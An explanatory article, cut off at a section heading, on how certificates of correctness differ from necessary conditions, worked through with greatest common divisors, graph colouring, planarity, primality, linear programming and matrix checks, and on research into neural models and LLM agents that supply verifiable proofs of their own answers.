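# Necessary invariants and efficiently checkable certificates of correctness

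## What is the difference between a necessary condition and a certificate?

In mathematics and computer science, checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Anyone who can add and multiply can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it and seeing whether the two sides agree, even without knowing how to solve the equation. Easy checking matters most when the person who receives an answer could not have produced it, for example when a planner relies on a program too complicated to follow, or when the answer comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is better at the task than any human.

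A *necessary condition*, or invariant, is a property that every correct answer has, so checking for it can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A *certificate*, or witness, is extra data supplied with an answer that lets an efficient, trusted procedure, called the *checker*, establish that the answer is correct. The checker reads the question, the answer and the certificate, then accepts or rejects. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the practice back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check on multiplication.

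To state the difference exactly, we first need to define "correct". A task is a relation R between questions x and answers y, and R(x, y) holds when y is a correct answer to x. The precise statement of that relation is the *specification*. A relation allows a question to have many correct answers, or none (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*). "Name a common divisor of 252 and 198 larger than 1" has five correct answers (2, 3, 6, 9 and 18), "name a common divisor larger than 20" has none, and "name the greatest common divisor" has exactly one. Because 6 is correct when the task is to name any common divisor but wrong when it is to name the greatest, a check is meaningful only once the relation is fixed.

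With R in hand, the definitions are two implications:

- I is a necessary condition if, for all x and y, R(x, y) ⇒ I(x, y).
- w is a certificate for y if W(x, y, w) holds, where W is a test such that, for all x, y and w, W(x, y, w) ⇒ R(x, y).

Correctness stands to the left of the arrow for a necessary condition and to the right of it for a certificate.

### The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198

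The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both without remainder. Suppose someone claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 6. An obvious check is whether 6 divides both numbers, and it does, since 252 = 42 · 6 and 198 = 33 · 6. But the answer is wrong, because 42 and 33 still share a factor of 3. A person could make this mistake by dividing out a 2, then a 3, and not noticing the other 3.

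The right answer, 18, passes the same check, since 252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18. So do 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, which means five of the six numbers that pass are wrong. The check still catches most random errors, since a person who guessed at random between 1 and 198 would fail it about 97 times in 100. But a solver who takes out common factors and stops too early passes every time, and the answer 1 passes for any pair of whole numbers. How strongly a pass supports an answer therefore depends on how wrong answers come about, and the check gives no information about that.

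Now suppose the answer 18 arrives together with two integers, 4 and −5. These are the certificate, and the checker uses them to confirm an identity:

18 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198

Any common divisor of 252 and 198 divides both 4 · 252 = 1008 and 5 · 198 = 990, so it also divides their difference, 18, and cannot be larger than 18. Since 18 itself divides both 252 and 198, it is their greatest common divisor. McConnell and colleagues prove in the same way that if g divides both a and b, and g = xa + yb for some integers x and y, then g is the greatest common divisor of a and b.

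The integers 4 and −5 come from Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

- 252 = 1 · 198 + 54
- 198 = 3 · 54 + 36
- 54 = 1 · 36 + 18
- 36 = 2 · 18

Reading these lines from the bottom up gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 · 54 − 198 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198. The checker can ignore this derivation, because a pair of integers found by luck would prove just as much. Other pairs also work, such as −7 and 9, since 9 · 198 − 7 · 252 is also 18.

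The checker must test both the identity and the divisibility. The number 36 satisfies an identity of the same form (36 = 8 · 252 − 10 · 198) and fails only because it does not divide 198. No pair of integers can certify the answer 6, because 252 and 198 are both multiples of 18. Every sum of their multiples is therefore a multiple of 18, and 6 is not.

### Four verdicts

A check of either kind can come out two ways, which gives four cases.

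| Check | Outcome | Verdict | Example with 252 and 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Violated | The answer is wrong | 12 does not divide 198 |
| Necessary condition | Satisfied | Open | 6 and 18 both divide both numbers |
| Certificate | Accepted | The answer is right | 18 with the integers 4 and −5 |
| Certificate | Rejected | Open | 18 with the integers 4 and −6 |

The rejected certificate in the example contains a slip. 4 · 252 − 6 · 198 is −180, so the checker rejects it even though 18 is the right answer. McConnell and colleagues draw the same distinction for software. When the checker rejects, either the program's output is bad or only the certificate is, and the user is told to treat the output as untrusted in both cases. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't imply that the output is wrong.

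A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever certificate comes with it, and *complete* if every correct answer has some certificate that it accepts. For checkers that make random choices, Amit and colleagues define soundness with a small error s, meaning that the checker accepts any wrong answer to any question with probability at most s. This bound must hold against every possible prover (the party that supplies the answer and argues for it), even one with unlimited computing power. The checker for the greatest common divisor has an s of zero.

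Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. Writing about program analysis in Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer points out that a tool that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Similarly, a checker that ignores certificates and accepts any answer satisfying the necessary condition I is complete, because every correct answer satisfies I, but it is unsound if any wrong answer also satisfies I.

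Completeness means that every correct answer has a certificate, but not that a given solver can find it. The extended Euclidean algorithm always finds the two integers needed to certify a greatest common divisor. On harder tasks, a solver may well have the right answer but be unable to certify it. A rejection is therefore evidence against an answer only to the extent that we would expect that particular solver to find a certificate if the answer were right.

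### Proving an answer wrong

Dividing 198 by 12 leaves a remainder of 6, so 12 cannot be the greatest common divisor of 198 and any other number. A violated necessary condition is thus a certificate that an answer is wrong. We can call this a *certificate of error*, meaning data e that passes a test E, where E(x, y, e) implies that y is not a correct answer to x. Failing tests and counterexamples are familiar examples.

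The divisibility check yields no certificate of error against 6, but the number 9 is one, because it divides both 252 and 198 and is larger than 6. It shows that 6 violates the condition "no larger number divides both", which every correct answer satisfies. A single number is enough to refute this condition, but confirming it directly means trying every larger candidate up to 198. Many necessary conditions are similarly quick to refute with the right counterexample but slow to confirm.

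A *consistency check* is a necessary condition that relates the answers to several questions. For example, 252 − 198 = 54, so any number that divides two of these numbers also divides the third. The pairs (252, 198) and (198, 54) therefore have the same greatest common divisor. If a solver answers 6 for one pair and 18 for the other, at least one answer is wrong, but the check does not show which. A solver that answers 6 for both pairs passes the check, even though the correct answer is 18.

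Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form of a necessary condition: if some relation P holds among the questions, then some relation Q must hold among the true answers, whatever those answers are. They apply it to chess engines and to language models that forecast events, where no human can say what the right output was. They note that for most rules it is hard to show that a model complies on all inputs, while one counterexample shows that it does not. They compare their search for answers people can be confident are incorrect with work that tries to extract answers people can be confident are correct.

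### Efficient checking, and an overseer who cannot match the system

Taken literally, the definition of a certificate allows some useless ones, and McConnell and colleagues describe two. In the first, the certificate is the complete record of a program's run, and the checker confirms that the record is accurate and ends in the answer y. This is easy to check, but proving that acceptance implies correctness would require proving the whole program correct. In the second, the test W is simply "y is a correct answer to x". The implication is then trivial, but running the checker amounts to solving the original problem. They therefore ask both that W be trivial to evaluate and that the implication from W to correctness have a simple proof. They concede that neither demand can be made mathematically strict, and that whether an algorithm counts as certifying is partly a matter of taste.

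Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, conventionally requires a short certificate and a fast checker, meaning that the certificate's length and the checker's running time are bounded by a polynomial in the length of the question. Amit and colleagues adopt polynomial time for their checkers, but add that the exact measure matters less than the requirement that checking must take less computation than honestly producing the answer and its proof. Otherwise the checker could do the computation itself without the prover.

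By that standard, 252 and 198 are a modest example. Euclid's algorithm needs four divisions, and the checker needs two divisions, two multiplications and a subtraction, so checking saves no work. For longer numbers, the number of divisions in Euclid's algorithm can grow in proportion to the number of digits, while the checker still performs five operations, and the two integers in the certificate never need to be longer than the original numbers. Even so, a computer finds greatest common divisors so quickly that a doubtful user could just recompute them, whereas certificates are indispensable for problems where recomputing is infeasible.

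An overseer is in that position when faced with a *superhuman task*, one on which the overseer can neither produce the correct answer nor recognise it unaided. The usual substitute for checking is a track record. Amit and colleagues object that accuracy is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. In their own experiments, a small language model trained on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000 gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. A user with a single output from that model cannot tell whether it is among the 0.2% that are wrong. A track record also requires questions with known answers, which become scarce when a system is more capable than the people marking it.

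Asking the system to explain itself does not establish that its answer is correct, because a model can argue fluently for a wrong answer. A certificate does not need to be persuasive, because the overseer relies on the checker and on a proof, done once, that whatever the checker accepts is correct. The overseer does not have to know how the system found the answer, or even, as McConnell and colleagues stress, why a certificate should exist for every correct answer. In the worked example, the overseer needs to follow the argument about common divisors but does not need to understand Euclid's algorithm.

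The same overseer can still use necessary conditions, which also require no insight into the system. Failing one can be a conclusive reason to reject an answer. Repeated passes support the answer only if we also assume something about which mistakes the system tends to make, and that assumption is hard to defend when nobody can recognise the system's mistakes.

### Two meanings of "soundness"

The word "soundness" is used in two nearly opposite ways in writing on these subjects. In the theory of proof systems, a checker is sound if it accepts no wrong answer. In bug finding, many authors call a tool sound if every violation it reports is a real error. Fluri and colleagues use this second meaning when they say that their strict rules favour soundness over completeness, since each violation they find is a true bug but they may find fewer of them. In the coding standard of the Software Engineering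 Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, an analysis tool is likewise sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it misses no violation. Meyer reverses these definitions, calling an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors.

Everyone calls a procedure sound if its claims are never false, but they differ over what those claims are. With a proof checker, the claim is that an answer is right, so a missed error makes the checker unsound. With a bug finder, the claim is that something is wrong, so a false alarm makes it unsound but a missed bug does not. The blog post *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* (2014) makes this point in its title. Meyer gives the example of a tool that wrongly labels working code as unreachable. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, he calls the mistake incompleteness, since it is a false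 alarm. If the tool belongs to a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake is unsoundness, because the compiler removes code that the program needs.

The test "does it divide both numbers?" is sound as a bug finder, because every number it flags is wrong, but unsound as a proof checker, because it accepts 6, which is also wrong. It is safest to reserve "sound" for checkers that accept no wrong answer, and to describe a bug finder like this one as raising no false alarms.

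## How does a certificate establish an answer, and can a model learn to supply one?

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer. Euclid's algorithm becomes one when it also returns the two integers, as it did for 252 and 198. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms and argue that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks.

The program that finds the answer can be arbitrarily complex and can even contain errors. The user has to trust only the *witness predicate*, which is the test W(x, y, w) from the definition of a certificate, and the checker that evaluates it.

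This raises the question of how we know the checker is correct. Mehlhorn, who wrote the survey with McConnell and colleagues, said in a 2014 talk that until 2011 his answer had been that checkers are simple enough to trust. By 2014 he and others had verified some of them with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved the theorem behind the certificate and that the checker's code accepts exactly the triples that meet the theorem's conditions. It may not be feasible to prove the same kind of result for the program that finds the answers.

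Certificates also make every input a program receives a test of that program, whereas an ordinary test needs an input whose correct answer is already known.

### Strong and weak certificates

Many programs are guaranteed to give a correct answer only for inputs that meet some *precondition*. Binary search, for example, finds a number in a list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be, and it works only if the list is sorted. McConnell and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong and a weak form of certification. A strongly certifying algorithm halts on every input, and its certificate either proves that the input violates the precondition or proves that the output is correct. A weakly certifying algorithm proves only that at least one of these holds, without showing which, and it may run forever on an input that violates the precondition.

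Suppose binary search looks for 11 in the list 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, 31. It stops between 9 and 14 and reports that 11 is absent. The positions of 9 and 14 are a weak certificate. Because they are adjacent, either 11 is absent or the list is unsorted. On the list 11, 5, 9, 14, 20, 31, the search stops at the same place and gives the same report, although 11 is the first entry. The certificate is still valid because this list is unsorted. To prove that 11 is absent without relying on the order, a checker would have to read every entry, which would take away the speed of binary search.

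McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program has a weakly certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor, but that some problems have no strongly certifying algorithm. The first result assumes a formal proof that the original program is correct, and they call the construction artificial. It doesn't help with neural networks, since nobody has such a proof for one. For most purposes, one still has to find a natural certificate for the specific task.

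### One certificate for yes and another for no

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. It is *bipartite* if we can colour every vertex red or green so that each edge joins a red vertex to a green one. A program that only answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a graph is bipartite gives its user no evidence to check.

The edges AB, BC, CD and DA form a square with vertices A, B, C and D. Colouring A and C red and B and D green certifies the answer "yes", and the checker only needs to compare the colours at the two ends of each edge. Adding the diagonal AC changes the answer to "no", and the certificate is the triangle ABC. If A is red, B must be green and C must be red, but an edge joins C to A. The same argument works for any cycle with an odd number of edges, because colours must alternate around the cycle and the starting vertex would end up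 needing the opposite colour.

An odd cycle lets a user confirm a "no" without knowing the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains one. Without the cycle, the user could confirm the answer directly only by ruling out every two-colouring, and a graph with 100 vertices has 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

A small change to the standard algorithm produces both certificates. The algorithm colours one vertex red, gives its neighbours the other colour, and continues outwards, recording which vertex each colour came from. If every edge joins vertices of different colours, the colouring is the certificate. Otherwise, some edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and the algorithm follows the recorded links from both ends back to where they meet. The two paths and this edge form a cycle, which is the other certificate. Its length is odd because the path lengths are both even or both odd, so they add up to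 an even number, and the edge adds one.

A bug led to the idea of certifying both answers. In 1991 LEDA, a popular library of graph and geometry programs, gained a test for whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no edges crossing. The test's algorithm was known to be correct, and the developers had tested the program on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program called non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake.

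The researcher's drawing was a certificate that the program had made an error. The program already returned an embedding (a description of how to draw the graph) whenever it answered "planar", so users could check that answer. It returned nothing to support the wrong answer, "non-planar".

Mehlhorn and Näher then made the program certify "non-planar" as well. By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar graph contains a copy of one of two small graphs, possibly with extra vertices along the edges, and the program returns such a copy as the certificate. One of the small graphs, K₅, has five vertices and an edge between every pair. The other, K₃,₃, has two groups of three vertices and an edge from each vertex to all three in the other group.

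A user who receives it needs only the easier fact that neither small graph is planar, which follows from Euler's formula. If a connected graph with n vertices and m edges is drawn without crossings, and the drawing divides the paper into f regions (counting the outside), then n + f = m + 2. K₅ has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so such a drawing would have 7 regions. Each region has at least three edges on its border, and each edge borders at most two regions, so 10 edges allow at most 6 regions. A similar count shows that K₃,₃ is not planar.

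Euler's formula also makes the "planar" answer easy to check. The certificate lists the edges at each vertex in counterclockwise order. For a connected graph with n vertices and m edges, the checker uses these lists to trace the regions, counts them to get f, and accepts if n + f = m + 2.

Certification initially made the program slower. The simplest way to find the Kuratowski copy is to go through the edges and delete each one whose removal leaves the graph non-planar. That took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while the old test took time proportional to the size itself. Mehlhorn and Näher later found a method as fast as the old test. The simple method calls the planarity test repeatedly, so if that test is faulty, the resulting subgraph may not be a Kuratowski copy, but the checker will then reject it.

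### Testing a prime and proving one

Primality has both a well-known necessary condition and a certificate. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime and does not divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n, or aⁿ⁻¹ ≡ 1 (mod n). Fermat's test to base a computes this remainder. A remainder other than 1 proves that n is composite, often without revealing a factor.

341 passes Fermat's test to base 2, although it is composite (341 = 11 · 31). Since 2¹⁰ = 1024 = 3 · 341 + 1, we have 2¹⁰ ≡ 1 (mod 341), and raising both sides to the 34th power gives 2³⁴⁰ ≡ 1. The test to base 3 shows that 341 is composite, because 3³⁴⁰ ≡ 56 (mod 341). But passing the test to more bases still does not prove that a number is prime, because the composite number 561 = 3 · 11 · 17 passes for every base that shares no factor with it.

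Vaughan Pratt described a certificate of primality in 1975. It relies on a theorem by Lucas, which adds a condition to Fermat's. A number n is prime if some base a satisfies both

- aⁿ⁻¹ ≡ 1 (mod n), and
- a⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ𐞥 ≢ 1 (mod n) for every prime q that divides n − 1.

For n = 29, the certificate gives the base 2 and the factorization 28 = 2² · 7. The checker has to raise 2 to three powers:

- 2²⁸ ≡ 1 (mod 29), as Fermat's condition requires.
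- 2¹⁴ ≡ 28 (mod 29), which is not 1. This deals with the prime factor 2, since 28/2 = 14.
- 2⁴ = 16, which is not 1. This deals with the prime factor 7, since 28/7 = 4.

This proves that 29 is prime because the smallest positive exponent for which a power of 2 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 29 must divide 28. Every divisor of 28 other than 28 itself divides 14 or 4, and the second and third results rule these out, so the exponent is 28. The first 28 powers of 2 therefore leave 28 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 28. None of these powers shares a factor with 29, so none of the remainders does either, and 29 has no divisor between 1 and itself.

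The proof assumes that 2 and 7 are the prime factors of 28, so the certificate must also prove that 7 is prime. It does so with base 3 and the factorization 6 = 2 · 3, since 3⁶ ≡ 1 (mod 7) while 3³ ≡ 6 and 3² ≡ 2. The last entry certifies 3 with base 2, and the checker accepts 2 as prime without proof.

Without these smaller certificates, the checker would be unsound. Suppose someone claims that 85 is prime, using base 4 and falsely listing 6 and 14 as the prime factors of 84. All three conditions hold, since 6 · 14 = 84, 4⁸⁴ ≡ 1 (mod 85), and 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ are both congruent to 16. But 85 = 5 · 17, so the claim is false. With the true prime factors 2, 3 and 7, the check fails because 4^(84/3) = 4²⁸ ≡ 1 (mod 85).

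The length of the whole certificate is at most proportional to the square of the number of digits. Finding it can be much harder than checking it, because the solver has to factor n − 1. For large numbers, practitioners therefore use certificates based on elliptic curves, which avoid that step. An algorithm known since 2002 decides primality in polynomial time without a certificate, but it is slower than checking a Pratt certificate.

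### Proving that no better answer exists

Optimisation problems seem harder to certify, because "this is the best" is a claim about every alternative. *Linear programming*, which maximises a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums, shows how a few numbers can settle it. Consider this problem:

- Maximise 3x + 2y
- subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0.

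The point (3, 1) satisfies every constraint and gives 3 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 11. Satisfying the constraints is only a necessary condition, and the point (0, 2) satisfies them too, with a value of 4. To prove that 11 is the maximum, add twice the first constraint to the third:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 · 4 + 3, which is 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every allowed point satisfies this inequality, so none gives a value above 11. The certificate is the list of multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each constraint. A checker confirms that the proposed point is allowed, that no multiplier is negative, that the weighted constraints add up to at least 3x + 2y, and that the resulting bound equals the claimed value.

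Other multipliers give valid but weaker bounds, which can still be useful. Multiplying the first constraint by 3 gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and because y is not negative, 3x + 2y ≤ 12. This proves that (3, 1) falls short of the optimum by at most 1, though it doesn't prove that (3, 1) is optimal.

Finding the best multipliers is a linear program called the *dual*. If the multipliers are u, v and w, the dual is to minimize 4u + 6v + 3w subject to u + v + w ≥ 3, u + 3v ≥ 2 and u, v, w ≥ 0. By the duality theorem, whenever the original problem has an optimum, the dual has the same optimal value, so every optimal answer has a certificate.

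The check is useful because solvers make mistakes. McConnell and colleagues report that CPLEX and SoPlex, two widely used solvers, fail on some problems because they compute with rounded numbers. They also report that Mathematica 4.2, when asked for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, returned 2. Substituting 2 into x = 1 exposes the error. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1, which certifies that no such x exists.

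A solution to a graph problem can also come with a bound that proves it optimal. A *matching* is a set of edges of which no two share a vertex, such as a way to pair up people who are willing to work together. McConnell and colleagues show a matching with five edges that leaves two vertices without a partner. To prove that six edges are impossible, the certificate gives each vertex a number, such that every edge either touches a vertex numbered 1 or joins two vertices with the same number, 2 or higher. In their example, four vertices are numbered 1, and each can be in at most one edge of the matching. Three vertices are numbered 2, and the matching can include at most one edge between them. No matching can therefore have more than 4 + 1 = 5 edges. The algorithm that finds such matchings is complicated, but the bound takes only a few lines to prove.

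### Checking a matrix product without a certificate

Some answers are easy to check even without a certificate. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a famous example in the 1970s. Suppose someone claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. The schoolbook method of multiplying A and B takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check instead picks a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, each with probability ½, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, because each step multiplies a matrix by a vector.

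The two vectors agree for every r if C is right, and differ with probability at least ½ if C is wrong. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry Dᵢⱼ, and row i of Dr is a sum that includes Dᵢⱼrⱼ. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so at most one of the two choices makes it zero.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the check compares (22, 50) with (22, 51) and rejects. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1) catch the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it.

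Each repetition of the check with an independently chosen vector at least halves the chance that a wrong product passes. After 20 rounds, that chance is below one in a million, no matter which entries are wrong. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

Agreement on any one vector r is only a necessary condition for C to be correct. Soundness comes from choosing r at random after C is fixed. A solver who knew that the checker always used (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

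### Models that prove their own answers

All these certificates come from algorithms that people designed to produce them. Amit and colleagues ask whether a neural network can learn to produce certificates too. They train only the solver and keep the checker, which they call the verifier, as a hand-written program with a proof of soundness.

The model receives a question x and gives an answer y. The verifier may then send the model a series of queries before accepting or rejecting. In the simplest case, the model sends one message, the certificate, and the verifier asks nothing. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that the verifier accepts when the questions come from a given distribution μ and the model supplies both the answers and the proofs. A model is *β-self-proving* if its verifiability is at least β.

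Verifiability gives a lower bound on accuracy. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, then a β-self-proving model is correct with probability at least β − s. Accuracy doesn't imply verifiability, because a model can always answer correctly without proving any of its answers.

Soundness holds for every question and every possible model, whereas verifiability describes one model on one distribution of questions. If a user asks something unlike the training questions, the model may fail more often to prove its answers, but it is no more able to make the verifier accept a wrong one.

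Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, the model learns from examples of successful proofs. Each example contains a question, a correct answer and the record of an exchange that ended in acceptance. The model learns to reproduce each example token by token, where tokens are the symbols it reads and writes.

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₖ for the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens it is supposed to produce, each in the light of everything before it. Their product is the chance that the model reproduces the example exactly. Averaged over the examples, this chance is the *agreement*, and training adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises it:

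(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ) · (∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂ + … + ∇log pₖ)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a quantity grows fastest. The agreement can never exceed the verifiability, because the verifier always accepts a reproduced copy of an accepted proof and can accept other proofs too. For example, a model that gave −7 and 9 for 252 and 198 would disagree with an example that contained 4 and −5, but the verifier would still accept its answer. Transcript learning therefore improves verifiability indirectly, by increasing agreement, which is a lower bound on verifiability.

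Amit and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the proof length. One assumption is that the agreement is a concave function of the parameters, which means roughly that it has a single peak. They acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for neural networks in general.

If an efficient program can already produce proofs, the trainer can run it to generate examples. Otherwise, the trainer can sometimes construct a question from its proof. For example, the hard part of producing Pratt's certificate for a prime p is factoring p − 1. A trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. But questions constructed this way contain patterns that come from the construction, and a model may learn those patterns instead of a method that works on other questions.

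The other method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* (RLVF), needs no examples of proofs. The model generates an answer and a proof, and the trainer runs the verifier. Only if the verifier accepts does the trainer update the parameters, to make the accepted sequence more likely. Amit and colleagues prove that the average update points exactly in the direction that increases verifiability. However, a model that never produces an acceptable proof never receives a useful signal, so they suggest using transcript learning first to give the model some ability that reinforcement learning can amplify.

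They regard the now common reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as an implementation of RLVF. The guarantee against wrong answers holds there only if the program that gives the reward is a sound checker.

### A small transformer learns greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tried both methods on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They trained it from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The certificate and the verifier's test were the same as for 252 and 198. They then tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen.

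In a variant called *annotated* transcript learning, the training examples include the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the certificate. The model also writes out such steps at test time, but a simple program removes them so that the verifier receives only the two integers.

| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability | Wrong answers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not measured | – |
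| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | about 3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | about 5% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | about 35% |

The paper gives slightly inconsistent figures for the RLVF run. Its table lists 78.3%, while the text reports an improvement from 40% to 79.3% and a figure caption puts the starting point at 48%. RLVF helped a great deal by any of these figures, but the run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. Annotated transcript learning reached a higher figure in 100,000 iterations, and the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each.

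After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but could prove it only 60.3% of the time, so it failed to certify a right answer on more than a third of all questions. Knowing an answer and certifying it are separate abilities, and a high score on one is little evidence of a high score on the other.

One plausible reason is that the answer is easier to guess than the certificate. The experiment uses base 210, which is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7, so a number's last digit shows which of those four primes divide it. That helps a model find many greatest common divisors without anything like Euclid's algorithm. The two integers in the certificate depend on the full values of both numbers, and a small error in either integer invalidates the proof.

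The table's last column follows from the others, because a verifier that accepts no wrong answers must reject all of them. It shows how informative a rejection is. With plain transcript learning, only about 3% of the rejected answers were wrong, so a rejection mostly meant that the model had failed to prove a right answer. With annotations, about a third of the rejected answers were wrong. These shares are rough because they are based on only a dozen or so wrong answers per 1,000 questions, but they suggest that as a model gets better at proving, a rejection becomes a more useful warning that the answer is wrong.

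Amit and colleagues tested whether the annotated models had merely learned to copy out a fixed number of steps of Euclid's algorithm. They calculated how often the algorithm finishes within the number of steps shown in training, which is the largest share of answers that a model limited to those steps could prove. The trained models exceeded this limit for every number of steps tested.

The experiment is small. Greatest common divisors can be computed without a neural network, and Euclid's algorithm supplies unlimited training proofs for them. Each task also needed a separately trained model and its own verifier.

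### Language-model agents as provers

General-purpose models do not need separate training for each task, and they can write programs to search for a certificate. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models prove claims to a verifier. Its benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases in three tiers. In 36 cases the model submits a single certificate. In another 40 it has to answer random challenges from the verifier over several messages, and a false claim has less than a 2⁻²³ chance of passing, or about one in eight million. The remaining 24 use existing tools for checking mathematical proofs, programs and logical formulas.

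In one of the single-certificate tasks, the model must find the largest flow through a network of pipes with limited capacity. It submits a flow and a *cut*, a way of separating the source from the destination. No flow can exceed the total capacity of the pipes that cross a cut, so if the submitted flow equals that capacity, the flow and the cut prove each other optimal, as the point and the multipliers did in the linear program.

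Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning that software let it run code and use other tools. Each agent had ten minutes and one attempt per case. The table shows five of the eleven combinations of model and software.

| Model | Single certificate (36) | Several messages (40) | Existing tools (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
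| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the scores measure the ability to prove claims, not to tell true claims from false ones. Shu and colleagues describe a possible extension in which an agent tries to prove both a claim and its opposite, and gets credit only if the verifier accepts exactly one. None of the published scores come from this extension. The selection of cases may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol, because a case was included only if Sol could finish it in time when given the reference solution. No other model was used to filter cases in this way.

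A low score could mean that the agent never found the certificate, which is the hard part of many of these tasks. Shu and colleagues therefore examined two models' failures on the 40 cases with several messages. Sol failed 16, and in 8 of those it had found a broadly correct method but did not complete the proof. Terra failed 31 and had a broadly correct method in 7 of those. Execution errors, such as a badly formatted message or a lost record of earlier replies, occurred in 44% of Sol's failures and 58% of Terra's.

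Tests with hints further separated Terra's difficulty in finding a method from its difficulty in carrying one out. Without hints, it passed 9 of the 40 cases. Hints about the general mathematical approach reduced the number of cases in which it lacked an adequate method from 24 to 18, but it still passed only 9 because it failed more often while carrying out a sound plan. Purely practical advice, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission, raised the number of passes to 14. With a strategy for the particular case, it passed 22.

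Tools mattered even more. On 18 of the single-certificate cases, Sol passed 12 and Terra passed 10 with tools, but each passed only 2 without them. Much of the models' measured ability to supply certificates therefore depends on being able to write and run programs.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether skill at proving carries over from one kind of proof to another. They had models write a study guide based on their attempts at the first two tiers, and gave it to a fresh agent that worked on an enlarged set of 48 cases with existing tools. The comparison group received a guide written without seeing any attempts. Terra's pass rate rose from 36% to 43% with its own guide and to 51% with Sol's. Sol's rose from 65% to 73%, but its results varied so much between runs that this gain could be due to chance. On two outside benchmarks, the guides raised most scores by one to five percentage points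 and lowered one slightly. The experiment did not change the models' parameters, so it does not show how much more they would gain from training on accepted proofs, as the small transformer did.

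## Which kinds of question can have short certificates?

The certificates described so far, such as two integers for a greatest common divisor or a triangle in a graph that is not bipartite, are all short. Complexity theorists study which families of questions, such as "is n prime?" for every whole number n, are guaranteed to have short certificates. As before, "short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the checker's running time are bounded by a polynomial in the length of the question.

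A family of yes-or-no questions is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short certificate that a quick, sound checker accepts, and in *co-NP* if every "no" has one. Both classes contain *P*, the class of families that a program can answer in polynomial time, because the checker can compute the answer without the certificate.

Some families belong to both NP and co-NP, so either answer has a short certificate. One example is "does m have a factor greater than 1 and less than k?" For m = 8,633 and k = 90, the answer is yes, and the factor 89 proves it. For k = 80, the answer is no, and the certificate is the prime factorization 8,633 = 89 · 97 plus Pratt certificates for the two primes. Since a number has only one prime factorization, every factor of 8,633 above 1 is at least 89.

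Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this family. Both answers always have short certificates, but for large numbers finding one can be infeasible.

### The travelling salesman

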